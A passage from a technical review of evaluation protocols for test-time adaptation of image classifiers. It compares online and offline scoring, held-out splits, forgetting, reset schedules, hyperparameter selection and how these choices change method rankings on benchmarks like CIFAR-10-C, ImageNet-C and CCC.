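Difference = [a(T+1) − a(1)]/T

If accuracy rises by 15 points over a CIFAR-10-C corruption of 157 batches, updating on each batch before scoring it, instead of after, adds about 0.1 points to the score. This holds if an update helps the batch it came from no more than any other batch.

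That assumption can fail. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with a small classifier that learns from a few correct labels during the test. At chosen points they made two copies of the model, kept the latest update in one and undid it in the other. Keeping the update raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch and lowered it by 0.20 points on the next. An evaluation that updates the model on each batch before predicting would record the gain, while one that predicts first would record the loss. Both effects are small and come from one network, trained on photos and tested on a dataset of drawings and paintings, so they show that the two orders can disagree but not how often.

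### Adapting to the whole test set before scoring

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues call the third procedure offline adaptation. The model first updates on all the test images and then classifies them again with the final weights. Tent's error on ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities, was 44.0% online and 42.3% offline.

The offline score could be better for two reasons. The early images get predictions from a fully adapted model, which would help any method that learns gradually. The model has also adapted to the images it is tested on, which would be an unfair advantage. To measure the second effect, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model to the CIFAR-100 training images, with the same corruptions, and tested it on the test images. Error fell from 37.3% to 34.2% because the training set is five times as large. With equal numbers of images, adapting to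 training images and adapting to test images gave errors that differed by less than 0.1 points.

Tent therefore learned almost nothing specific to individual images, and most of the 1.7-point difference on ImageNet-C comes from making predictions while still learning. The check covers only Tent in short runs, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for CoTTA or for 20 cycles through the same photographs.

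The gap between online and offline error shrinks with longer adaptation. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues trained a digit classifier on house numbers and adapted it to handwritten digits. Its error was 12.5% online and 10.0% offline after one pass, and 8.4% online and 8.2% offline after ten.

The Tent paper contains both kinds of result, so readers can easily mix them up. Its main CIFAR-10-C error of 14.3% is offline, while its 44.0% error on ImageNet-C is online. Wang, Fink and colleagues reported 18.6% for Tent on CIFAR-10-C, but they used an episodic online test and a different network, so the gap doesn't mean that either group made a mistake.

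The full adaptation of Schneider and colleagues, which re-estimates the normalization statistics on all 50,000 images, is also offline. Blending in the statistics of a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, and using 16 to 32 images brought it close to the 62.2% of full adaptation. Re-estimating the statistics online in batches of 64 therefore loses very little accuracy, whereas Tent loses more because its weights keep improving over many batches.

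Testing on the images that guided the adaptation is much riskier when the method has labels for some of them. PORTAL, a system by Zhang, Li and colleagues, obtains a few correct labels and uses them to choose among several fixed prediction rules. In a related experiment on pictures of office and household objects, they obtained labels for three images in each batch of eight and chose one of four rules. The table shows the gain over always using the best default rule.

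| Images that count | Gain from choosing (points) |
|---|---|
| All eight images in the current batch | 1.37 |
| The five images without bought labels | 0.06 |
| The next batch | −0.09 |

Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the images whose labels had been used to make the choice. The other images were also easier. The default rule's accuracy was 92.8% on them and 88.8% on all images, so the two rules have to be compared on the same images, as they were here.

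### Effects on other corruptions

Held-out photographs can also show how adapting to one corruption affects performance on the others. The ROID paper adapts a ResNet-50 on 40,000 ImageNet-C images with a single corruption, then tests it on the remaining 10,000 photographs with each of the 15 corruptions and with none. It repeats this for every corruption, at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001.

The table shows some of their results as the error at the higher rate minus the error at the lower rate, so negative numbers mean that stronger adaptation helped. The method minimizes entropy, giving extra weight to confident and varied predictions. In the rows marked "averaged", it also continually averages the model's weights with the source weights, as ROID does.

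| Adapted to | Version | Same corruption | Shot noise | Fog | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Plain | −5.1 | −5.4 | +3.0 | +3.6 |
| Gaussian noise | Averaged | −3.0 | −2.8 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | Plain | −7.9 | +1.3 | +5.9 | +5.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | Averaged | −5.3 | −1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Brightness | Plain | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Brightness | Averaged | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

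The column for the same corruption compares matched-split scores. The gains there are on new photographs, so the model learned something about the corruption itself. Adapting to Gaussian noise helped just as much with shot noise, but it made the model worse on fog and clean images. A streamed score on Gaussian noise alone would include the gain but not the losses on fog and clean images. Averaging the model's weights with the source weights reduces the gain on noise and glass blur by two to three points and removes most of those losses.

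Wrong predictions cause some of the damage, but specializing in one kind of picture also raises error on others, even if every label is right. When the model trained on the correct labels for glass blur instead of its own predictions, stronger training lowered its error on glass blur by 8.1 points but raised it by 4.4 points on fog and 2.9 on clean images.

The table compares two strengths of adaptation, so a positive number for fog doesn't mean that the adapted model did worse than the source model there. Small differences also mean little. If only one of the two versions is right on a tenth of the 10,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so chance could explain every change in the brightness rows except perhaps the −0.8.

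### Forgetting and retention

Copies of the model make it possible to measure forgetting without disturbing the run. In the long experiments of Kerssies and colleagues, the model adapted repeatedly to paintings, clip art and sketches. After each pass they copied it, tested the copy on held-out images of the kind it was originally trained on, and threw the copy away. The adapting model never saw those images. Their forget rate is

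Forget rate = accuracy on source images before adaptation − accuracy after adaptation

They also measured the forget rate in single passes on DomainNet and on CORe50, a collection of videos of household objects in 11 indoor and outdoor settings. The table gives the rates in percentage points.

| Original training images → new images | Re-estimated statistics | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50, outdoor → indoor | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
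| CORe50, one setting → ten others | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| DomainNet, photographs → other styles | 0.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| DomainNet, paintings → other styles | 0.0 | 5.4 | 13.4 |

CoTTA forgot more than Tent in three of the four single passes. In the long experiment on DomainNet, CoTTA's forgetting grew slowly and linearly with the number of passes, while Tent's accelerated. Kerssies and colleagues had deliberately set CoTTA to learn quickly in the short tests, and they consider this a reason for its high forget rates there. A single pass is therefore a poor guide to which method will forget less over many passes.

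Tables of results should report forgetting in its own column. In the experiment that started from paintings, CoTTA beat Tent on each of the three new styles, by 1.7 points on average. But Tent has the higher published mean, 75.8% against 75.3%, because that mean also includes accuracy on paintings before and after adaptation. The mean alone doesn't show that CoTTA adapted better and forgot more.

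The copy should also be frozen during its test, because a model that updates while being tested for forgetting can relearn some of what it had lost, or lose more. CoTTA and re-estimated statistics are the same model before any update, but their first scores on the original photographs were 97.8% and 98.2%, which suggests that CoTTA was already adapting during that test.

Some experiments allow such relearning on purpose. The ROID evaluation, following Niu and colleagues, alternated each ImageNet-C corruption with the full set of 50,000 clean images and let the model adapt throughout. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose steadily, EATA largely prevented the rise, and ROID stayed close to the source model's error. This procedure measures how well a camera's model would perform when good conditions return, but not how much it had forgotten just before they returned. The clean images are also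 the same photographs that the model has been adapting to in corrupted form.

Scoring frozen copies of the model can separate retention from relearning when a corruption returns. In this invented example, the source model correctly classifies 50% of held-out foggy images, and the numbers below are matched-split scores on the same images later in the run.

| Checkpoint | Score on fog |
|---|---|
| After the first visit to fog | 70% |
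| Just before the second visit | 64% |
| After the second visit | 71% |

The model lost 6 points between the visits and regained 7 during the second, ending 1 point ahead. Just before fog returned, it still had (64 − 50)/(70 − 50), or 70%, of its original gain. Streamed scores would not separate these changes. The first visit might have a streamed score of 64%, because it includes the climb from 50%, and the second a score of 69%. Most of this 5-point improvement would come from the better starting point, as the model was only 1 point better at the end of the second visit than at the end of the first. Some of the retained gain may also come from general adaptation, which testing on a corruption left out of the run would show.

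The extra testing is practical if the checkpoints are well chosen. Suppose a 20-cycle run on CIFAR-10-C uses half the photographs for adaptation and half for testing. The stream then contains 20 × 15 × 5,000 = 1.5 million images. Testing a copy of the model on all 15 corruptions after every visit would take 22.5 million predictions. Testing each corruption only before and after its own visits takes 3 million, and each of these takes less compute than a prediction in the stream because it needs no update.

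### Splitting by photograph

It is easy to choose the held-out images wrongly with these benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C has 150,000 images at severity 5, made from only 10,000 photographs. If an experimenter randomly assigns half of the images to testing, a photograph of a dog may be in the test set with fog and in the stream with noise. The chance that none of the 14 other versions of a test photograph is in the stream is 1/2¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000, so almost every test photograph would also be in the stream with a different corruption.

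The split therefore has to keep all versions of a photograph in the same group, including other severities and the clean original. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10-C. They assigned 5,000 photographs to a query group, for which PORTAL may request labels, and 5,000 to an evaluation group, and kept these assignments for all 15 corruptions and all three source models.

For CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, a hash of each image's identity determined whether the image went to the query group or the evaluation group. A hash turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Even numbers could go to the query group, for example, and odd numbers to the evaluation group. The split then doesn't depend on the order of the images, the random seed or the computer, so separate laboratories can reproduce it without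 exchanging a list.

If the hash uses file names, two copies of one picture under different names can land on opposite sides of the split. Zhang, Li and colleagues found only 15,176 distinct pictures among the 15,588 files in Office-Home, the collection behind the experiment with eight-image batches, and they kept all copies of a picture in the same group. Hashing the exact image content would also keep identical copies together, but not copies that were cropped or saved again with different compression.

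A simple rule can also keep the classes balanced. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026), a study of adaptation for smart glasses, holds out the third to twelfth image of each ImageNet class for its final evaluation. These 10,000 photographs, exactly ten per class, are tested under 63 mixtures of corruptions. Using a hash to hold out a fifth of ImageNet's 50 validation images per class would also give an average of ten, but the number would vary between classes with a standard deviation of about 2.8. This imbalance would barely affect average accuracy, but it would matter more when checking whether an adapted model has stopped predicting certain classes.

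Splitting by photograph keeps the test images new, but the stream can still repeat photographs from one corruption to the next. In a smaller experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues also avoided this repetition by giving each of four successive corruptions its own 1,600 photographs.

### The costs of a matched split

A matched-split score leaves out the mistakes a model makes while adapting, which matter to anyone who relies on its early predictions. In the 50-batch example, with 64 images per batch, method A has the higher final score but misclassifies 320 of the first 640 images, compared with about 154 for method B.

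Photographs held out for testing also can't be used for adaptation. Setting aside half of CIFAR-10-C leaves 79 batches per corruption instead of 157, so methods that adapt slowly have less time to learn. At 80% accuracy, testing on 5,000 photographs instead of 10,000 raises the standard error from 0.40 to 0.57 percentage points. Running the test a second time with the halves swapped uses every photograph for testing but doubles the number of runs.

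Freezing a model also requires deciding what to include in the frozen copy. CoTTA has a student and a teacher, and the copy should include whichever network gives the predictions. Batch normalization is harder to handle because a model with frozen weights still needs a mean and standard deviation for each channel.

If the copy recomputes its normalization statistics from each test batch, the score depends on the size and composition of those batches. Accuracy with re-estimated statistics is far lower on label-correlated batches than on shuffled ones, even when the weights are the same. A method that fails on a label-correlated stream for this reason could still score well on shuffled held-out images.

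If the copy instead keeps the statistics from its latest batches, a model that has just adapted to fog would normalize noisy images with statistics for fog. Its low score on noise would look like forgetting, even if the model would recover as soon as it computed statistics from a batch of noisy images. A third option is to estimate the statistics once for each corruption, on a fixed set of adaptation images, and use them for every method and checkpoint whose normalization allows it. This isolates the effect of the learned weights, but it leaves out any benefit from the more robust statistics of a method like RoTTA.

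Zhang, Li and colleagues instead streamed whole batches and used all the images in each batch to compute its statistics, but scored only those in the evaluation group. This keeps the effect of arrival order visible. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, re-estimated statistics combined with mirrored copies of the images gave an accuracy of 59.7% when the images arrived style by style and 22.6% when they arrived class by class. The unchanged source model scored 50.9%. However, the evaluation images help set the statistics that normalize them, so they are no longer fully held out.

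## How protocol choices change the ranking of methods

Papers on test-time adaptation usually rank methods by score, but the ranking can change with the protocol because protocol choices affect some methods more than others. Scoring every prediction penalizes methods that adapt slowly, and a long run exposes unstable ones.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of entries and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

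τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of entries, C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number of pairs that change order. Identical rankings have τ = 1, reversed rankings have τ = −1, and unrelated rankings have τ near 0. Suppose one protocol ranks four methods W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, Y, Z, X. Two of the six pairs change order (X with Y, and X with Z), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

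Hoang and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment has 11 entries, including the source model. The table ranks them by error in the first and last of the 20 cycles.

| Entry | Rank in cycle 1 | Rank in cycle 20 | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| ROID | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TRIBE | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| PeTTA | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| RoTTA | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| RDumb | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| RMT | 7 | 4 | 3 |
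| MECTA | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| LAME | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Source model | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| CoTTA | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The last column counts each pair twice and adds up to 46, so 23 of the 55 pairs change order and τ = (32 − 23)/55 = 0.16. For two unrelated rankings of 11 entries, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the order in the first cycle is almost useless for predicting the order in the last.

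EATA, TRIBE and RoTTA beat the source model by more than 13 points in the first cycle but had errors of at least 99% in the last. Of the 23 pairs that change order between those cycles, 20 include at least one of these three methods. Among the other eight entries, only 3 of 28 pairs change order, and Kendall's τ is 0.79. The first-cycle ranking of those eight is therefore fairly close to their last-cycle ranking, but first-cycle results don't show which leading methods will fail later.

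Tau gives every pair of methods equal weight, however small the difference in their errors. By the last cycle, CoTTA has an error of 99.7% and TRIBE 99.9%, both about as bad as guessing, but this pair counts as much as the pair of EATA and PeTTA. The next table gives tau for other pairs of rankings from Hoang and colleagues. The last four comparisons each contain one tie, which counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

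| Rankings compared | Pairs that change order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, cycle 1 and cycle 20 | 23 of 55 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet-C, cycle 1 and the 20-cycle average | 21 of 55 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet-C, the 20-cycle average and cycle 20 | 7 of 55 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10-C, cycle 1 and cycle 20 | 6 of 55 | 0.76 |
| 20-cycle averages on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C | 16 of 55 | 0.40 |

The order on CIFAR-10-C is more stable partly because EATA and CoTTA had already failed there in the first cycle.

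### One pass and longer streams

Press and colleagues ran the same methods on several streams. One is concatenated ImageNet-C, a single pass through the 15 corruptions with 50,000 images each. Another is a single pass through ImageNet-3DCC, whose 12 corruptions account for scene geometry. A third is CCC, their own benchmark of slowly blending corruptions, which is ten times as long as concatenated ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50. Two of the methods in it are new here. RPL combines a teacher with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, and CPL uses a learned adaptation loss.

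| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 31.5% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5% | 35.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 24.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| RPL | 21.8% | 30.0% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| SLR | 12.4% | 12.2% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| CPL | 3.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
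| CoTTA | 34.0% | 37.6% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 43.6% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 42.7% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| τ with the first column | 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

ETA is 2 points ahead of EATA on a single pass through concatenated ImageNet-C but 34 points behind it on CCC-Medium. CoTTA beats re-estimated statistics by 2.5 points on the same single pass but trails them by 27.7 points on CCC-Easy. Someone who saw only the single-pass results might choose the method in each pair that does much worse on a long stream.

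The two single passes produce very similar rankings (τ = 0.91) even though they use different corruptions, so the kind of stream affects the ranking more than the list of corruptions does. CCC differs from the single passes in length, blending of corruptions and steadiness of difficulty, so these results can't show which of those features reorders the methods. RDumb comes first and CPL last in every column.

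### Resetting at fixed intervals

RDumb is ETA with a reset to the source model after every 1,000 updates, or every 64,000 images with batches of 64.

To choose the reset interval, Press and colleagues joined the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 and looped them until the model had received 750,000 images, or about 3.75 cycles of 200,000. They tested every order of the four. Accuracy was 42.1% when they reset the model every 125 updates, 44.4% at 250, 46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000, 46.5% at 1,500 and 46.4% at 2,000. The exact interval therefore matters little above 500 updates.

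ETA and RDumb use the same loss, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of resetting. This gap is 2.7 points on concatenated ImageNet-C and 37.8 points on CCC-Medium. Because RDumb resets every 1,000 updates, a method that scores lower on the same stream has gained less from all its updates than RDumb gains from at most its last 1,000. This is a strong argument for including RDumb as a baseline in any long test.

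RDumb's success shows that the methods Press and colleagues tested made poor use of long memory, not that long memory is useless. Resetting also helps less when the underlying method is stable. When Lim and colleagues added the same periodic resets to ROID, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 15.4% on CCC-Hard, but fell slightly on CCC-Easy (from 49.9% to 49.7%) and CCC-Medium (from 40.5% to 40.1%).

The choice of network also affects the comparison. Press and colleagues tested RDumb and EATA with nine networks, and RDumb was more accurate with seven of them on CCC-Medium but with only five on CCC-Hard.

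### Two different versions of RDumb

Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images and attribute that value to Press and colleagues. But Press and colleagues reset after every 1,000 updates, each on 64 images, so their version resets only once every 64,000 images.

Resetting after every 1,000 images limits RoTTA, the method underlying Hoang and colleagues' version, to about 16 updates between resets. With an update rate of 0.001, the teacher moves only 1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6% of the way towards the student in that time, compared with 63% over the original 1,000 updates. The normalization statistics move faster, at 5% per update, and cover 56% of the distance. The resulting score therefore mostly reflects partly adapted statistics.

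Changing only the reset interval changes the ranking. On CIFAR-10-C, the version with resets has an average error of 31.9% when it resets after 1,000 images, slightly worse than LAME's 31.1%, but its error falls to 24.8% when it resets after every cycle. On ImageNet-C, the same change lowers its error from 72.8% to 67.6%, below RMT's 71.8%. PeTTA stays ahead with either interval, but its lead on CIFAR-100-C shrinks to 0.3 points.

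Hoang and colleagues did not test resetting every 64,000 images, and the error at that interval is hard to guess from their other results. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 36.6% with a reset every 1,000 images, 43.6% every 10,000, and 35.4% every 150,000.

### When resets line up with cycles

A periodic reset can fall into step with a repeated sequence of corruptions. Let a cycle have L batches, and let the method reset every P batches. Reset number k comes kP mod L batches into a cycle, where "mod" means the remainder after division. The pattern of resets then repeats after

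P / gcd(P, L) cycles

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If P divides L exactly, the resets come at the same points in every cycle. The formula works equally well with images instead of batches.

| Loop | Cycle length | Reset interval | Pattern repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 75,000 images | 1,000 images | 1 cycle |
| The same loop with the original interval | 75,000 images | 64,000 images | 64 cycles |
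| Lim and colleagues, four corruptions | 316 batches | 1,000 batches | 250 cycles |
| Invented: eight corruptions with 8,000 images each | 64,000 images | 64,000 images | 1 cycle |

In the invented loop, every cycle starts from the source model. The error curve would be level whatever the method did during the cycle, and the test would keep measuring the first visit to each corruption. Shuffling the corruptions within each cycle wouldn't help, because the cycle length would stay the same. Starting the reset clock at a random point in each run, or varying the length of each visit, would keep the resets from always falling at the start of a cycle.

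Even without a repeating pattern, the timing of a single reset can change the ranking. Lim and colleagues' loop has 316 batches per cycle if the last batch of each corruption is only partly full. RDumb's sixth reset then comes four batches before the twentieth and final cycle begins. This explains why ETA with RDumb was ahead of plain ETA in the nineteenth cycle but behind it in the twentieth.

### Resets that respond to the model's predictions

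Two methods from 2026 reset when the model appears to be in trouble instead of at fixed intervals. ASR, the method of Lim and colleagues, averages the network's raw scores over each batch, converts the averages into probabilities p(c), and computes their concentration:

K = Σ p(c) log p(c)

This is the entropy formula without the minus sign. With 1,000 classes, K is −6.9 if the probability is split equally among all of them, and −2.3 if it is split equally among only ten. ASR resets when K rises above its own running average, restoring at least the half of the layers nearest the output, and more if K is far above the average. Because ASR compares K with a running average, it can handle a stream whose batches always contain few classes.

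Lim and colleagues also compared reset rules without ASR's other parts. They added each rule to ROID and averaged accuracy over one run at each CCC difficulty.

| Reset rule added to ROID | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.9% |
| Every 1,000 batches (RDumb) | 34.5% |
| Extremely confident predictions (SAR) | 31.7% |
| Large shift from the source data (DA-TTA) | 32.4% |
| Concentrated predictions, partial reset (ASR) | 37.3% |

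Partial resets lose less accuracy than full ones. On CCC-Hard, about 40% of RDumb's full resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by 11.6 points on average, and the model took 214 batches to recover. ASR resets only part of the model. A similar share of its resets (38%) were harmful, but the average loss was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings using 5% of one of the nine CCC-Hard streams in their main test. Without that stream, ROID averages 22.1% with ASR and 15.3% with RDumb, so tuning on the test data hardly affects the result.

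ASR takes several cycles to improve accuracy. In the loop of four corruptions, ETA with ASR was less accurate than plain ETA in each of the first seven cycles and more accurate in each of the remaining 13. A comparison over only the first five cycles would have ranked plain ETA higher.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions, or their distance from a reference distribution, moves more than a set number of standard deviations from its recent average. On CCC-Medium streams of a million images, the best version reached 44.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. The gain was 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and 0.5 points when they changed slowest. These results are weaker evidence than those for ASR, because the threshold was the best of three tried on CCC-Medium itself.

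### Choosing settings without labels

A method's score also depends on its learning rate and other settings. A researcher with a labelled benchmark can try several values and publish the best result, but a deployed system has no labels with which to compare them. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a major obstacle to fair evaluation. Choosing settings is especially difficult in an online test because each update depends on all the earlier ones.

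One solution is to choose settings using a surrogate that needs no labels, such as the entropy of the predictions.

| Learning rate | Method A, accuracy | Method A, entropy | Method B, accuracy | Method B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 62% | 1.9 | 61% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 70% | 1.2 | 65% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.1 | 60% | 0.9 |

Using labels to choose the learning rate gives both methods the middle rate, and A wins by 70% to 65%. Choosing the rate that produces the lowest entropy gives both the highest rate, and B wins by 60% to 2%. Entropy is an especially risky substitute for labels when a method minimizes it, because a collapsed model can be extremely confident.

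*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared existing methods using settings chosen by such surrogates. The surrogates worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only strategies that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the pre-training data. The only method that was robust to the selection strategy restored the source model at every step, which kept the effects of a bad setting from lasting. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports a similar problem in medical image segmentation, where entropy and consistency fluctuate too much under changed conditions to give stable performance across hospitals.

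Another solution is to tune on different corruptions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes choosing all settings on the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions and then using the same settings for other datasets.

EATA's results show that tuning on separate data can still lead to a bad choice. Press and colleagues used the extra corruptions to try eight strengths of EATA's penalty on drift. A strength of 100 gave the highest accuracy, 47.1%, and the original value of 2,000 gave the lowest, 44.0%. They then tested both values on the actual benchmarks.

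| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA, strength 100 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| EATA, strength 2,000 | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The weaker penalty was better on concatenated ImageNet-C, the benchmark most similar to the tuning data, but it cut EATA's accuracy on CCC-Hard by more than half. Tuning data should therefore match the final test in length and difficulty as well as corruption type.

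Press and colleagues kept EATA's strength setting at 2,000 because that value did best on CCC. This in effect chose the setting with CCC's test labels, which helped EATA there but put it at a disadvantage on concatenated ImageNet-C. If they had chosen it on the extra corruptions, as they did RDumb's interval, EATA would have beaten ETA on concatenated ImageNet-C by 2.9 points and matched RDumb. Whether EATA ranks above ETA therefore depends on both the stream and the strength setting.

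### Time limits

Most evaluations let a method take as long as it needs for each batch, but in practice a camera keeps producing images while the method runs. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, used a stream that delivers images at a constant speed, so slower methods have fewer images to adapt to. In this setting SHOT, a simple method from 2020, overtook the newer SAR, which calculates two gradients for every update. *Tempora* (2026) also evaluates adaptation under time limits.

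Measurements by Lim and colleagues make it possible to estimate the effect for two other methods. On their hardware, ROID took 0.125 seconds per batch and ROID with ASR took 0.200. Their accuracies, averaged over one run at each CCC difficulty, were 33.9% and 38.3%, while the source model's was 17.3%. Suppose a batch arrives every 0.125 seconds, and a second processor running the source model classifies any batch that the adapting model misses. ROID keeps up and still scores 33.9%. With ASR, the model can process only 62.5% of the batches:

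0.625 × 38.3% + 0.375 × 17.3% = 30.4%

ROID alone is now ahead by 3.5 points. ASR regains the lead once batches arrive more than about 0.158 seconds apart.

This estimate assumes that ASR is equally accurate on the batches it processes, even though it makes fewer updates. It also assumes that the source model classifies the batches ASR misses. If a recent copy of the adapted model classified them instead, ASR would lose much less accuracy and might stay ahead. A time-limited ranking therefore applies only to a specified frame rate, hardware and method of handling missed batches.

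### Reversals with one cause and with several

A reversal in ranking is most informative when only one thing has changed, so the table collects cases in which the same researchers compared the same methods on the same data. Results for CIFAR-10-C and the first ImageNet-C case are error rates, and the others are accuracies.

| What changed | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle in the score, ImageNet-C: 1 or 20 | EATA beats PeTTA, 60.4% to 65.3% error | PeTTA beats EATA, 60.2% to 99.0% error |
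| Reset interval, CIFAR-10-C: 1,000 images or a full cycle | LAME beats RDumb, 31.1% to 31.9% error | RDumb beats LAME, 24.8% to 31.1% error |
| EATA's penalty, concatenated ImageNet-C: 2,000 or 100 | ETA beats EATA, 43.8% to 41.8% accuracy | EATA beats ETA, 46.7% to 43.8% accuracy |
| EATA's penalty, CCC-Hard: 2,000 or 100 | EATA beats re-estimated statistics, 8.7% to 6.8% accuracy | Re-estimated statistics beat EATA, 6.8% to 3.8% accuracy |

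Döbler and colleagues also found that rankings reversed when easy corruptions came before hard ones. These cases show that the protocol or setting can decide which method wins. The first case isolates the cause less well than the others, because a method in a later cycle has both made more updates and revisited the corruptions more times.

Comparisons between papers are harder to interpret. Hoang and colleagues report that PeTTA beats ROID by 1.9 points on ImageNet-C, averaged over 20 cycles. Lim and colleagues report that ROID beats PeTTA, with 48.3% accuracy against 31.6%, in a single pass with correlated labels.

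The number of cycles probably does not fully explain why PeTTA lost its lead. ROID was also ahead in Hoang and colleagues' first cycle, but only by 2.6 points, and it beat PeTTA by 25 points over Lim and colleagues' own 20-cycle loop. The studies also differ in the number of images, the list or order of the corruptions, the code and the settings. No one can tell from the published scores which of these differences was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to start with one study's set-up and change one factor at a time to match the other's.

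When two studies report different scores for one method, their scores for other methods can help locate the cause. On concatenated ImageNet-C, Press and colleagues and Lim and colleagues report similar accuracies for ETA (43.8% and 43.6%), RDumb (46.5% and 46.4%) and CoTTA (34.0% and 35.5%), but different ones for EATA (41.8% and 47.8%). The streams are evidently similar, so the EATA gap probably comes from how the studies ran that method.

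One known difference from the official code supports this. EATA needs sample images to estimate which parameters are important, and the official code uses clean ImageNet photographs. Press and colleagues instead used the first 2,000 images of the test stream, because they think a method should not have access to the original data at test time. The difference also affects a main conclusion. On CCC-Hard, EATA's accuracy stays well above the source model's in Press and colleagues' results (8.7% against 1.5%) but falls below it in those of Lim and colleagues (0.8% against 1.3%).

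### The case for one standard protocol

Because the choice of protocol can easily change rankings, one reason to use a shared protocol is that researchers can compare new results with old ones without rerunning everything. Lim and colleagues change corruptions at fixed intervals in their main tests to allow such comparisons, and Hoang and colleagues keep one corruption order so that others can repeat their experiment.

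A standard also prevents researchers from picking a protocol that favours their own method. Suppose a researcher's method and four others are equally good, and the researcher tries six independent protocols. The researcher's method has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of coming first in at least one. Results from real protocols are correlated, so the true chance would be lower.

These are good reasons to standardize, but they don't make the standard test a good guide to other conditions. Concatenated ImageNet-C was a shared protocol, and ETA ranked near the top on it, but the results didn't reveal that ETA fails on longer streams. A single standard also encourages researchers to tune their methods to one stream for years. The agreement between the two single passes suggests that a standard ranking is informative about similar streams, but the lower agreement with CCC shows that it is less informative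 about different ones.

A small fixed set of protocols would let researchers compare papers directly and easily recognize a method that wins only on short streams. The set could include a short pass, a long stream and a label-correlated stream, with one rule for choosing settings and a requirement to publish all the results.

### What a report needs to state

A ranking is interpretable only if readers can tell which conditions it applies to. A report should state:

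- **The source model:** its architecture, training data and accuracy without adaptation, and which of its parameters each method may change.
- **The stream:** the corruptions, severities and their order, the number of images per visit, the number of cycles, and whether photographs return.
- **Batches and labels:** the batch size, the number of updates, and whether images of the same class arrive together.
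- **Resets:** what triggers them, which parameters they restore, and the interval in both updates and images.
- **The score:** whether it counts predictions made during adaptation or tests a frozen copy, whether the update comes before the prediction, and the results over time as well as their average.
- **The settings:** every value the researchers tried, the data and criterion they used to choose, and whether competing methods had the same opportunity for tuning.
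- **Simple baselines:** the source model, re-estimated statistics and, for long runs, periodic resets. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that well-tuned simple baselines can match sophisticated methods.
- **Computing time:** the time per batch, the hardware, and what happens to images that arrive while the model is busy.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs, what varied between them, and the spread of the differences between methods.
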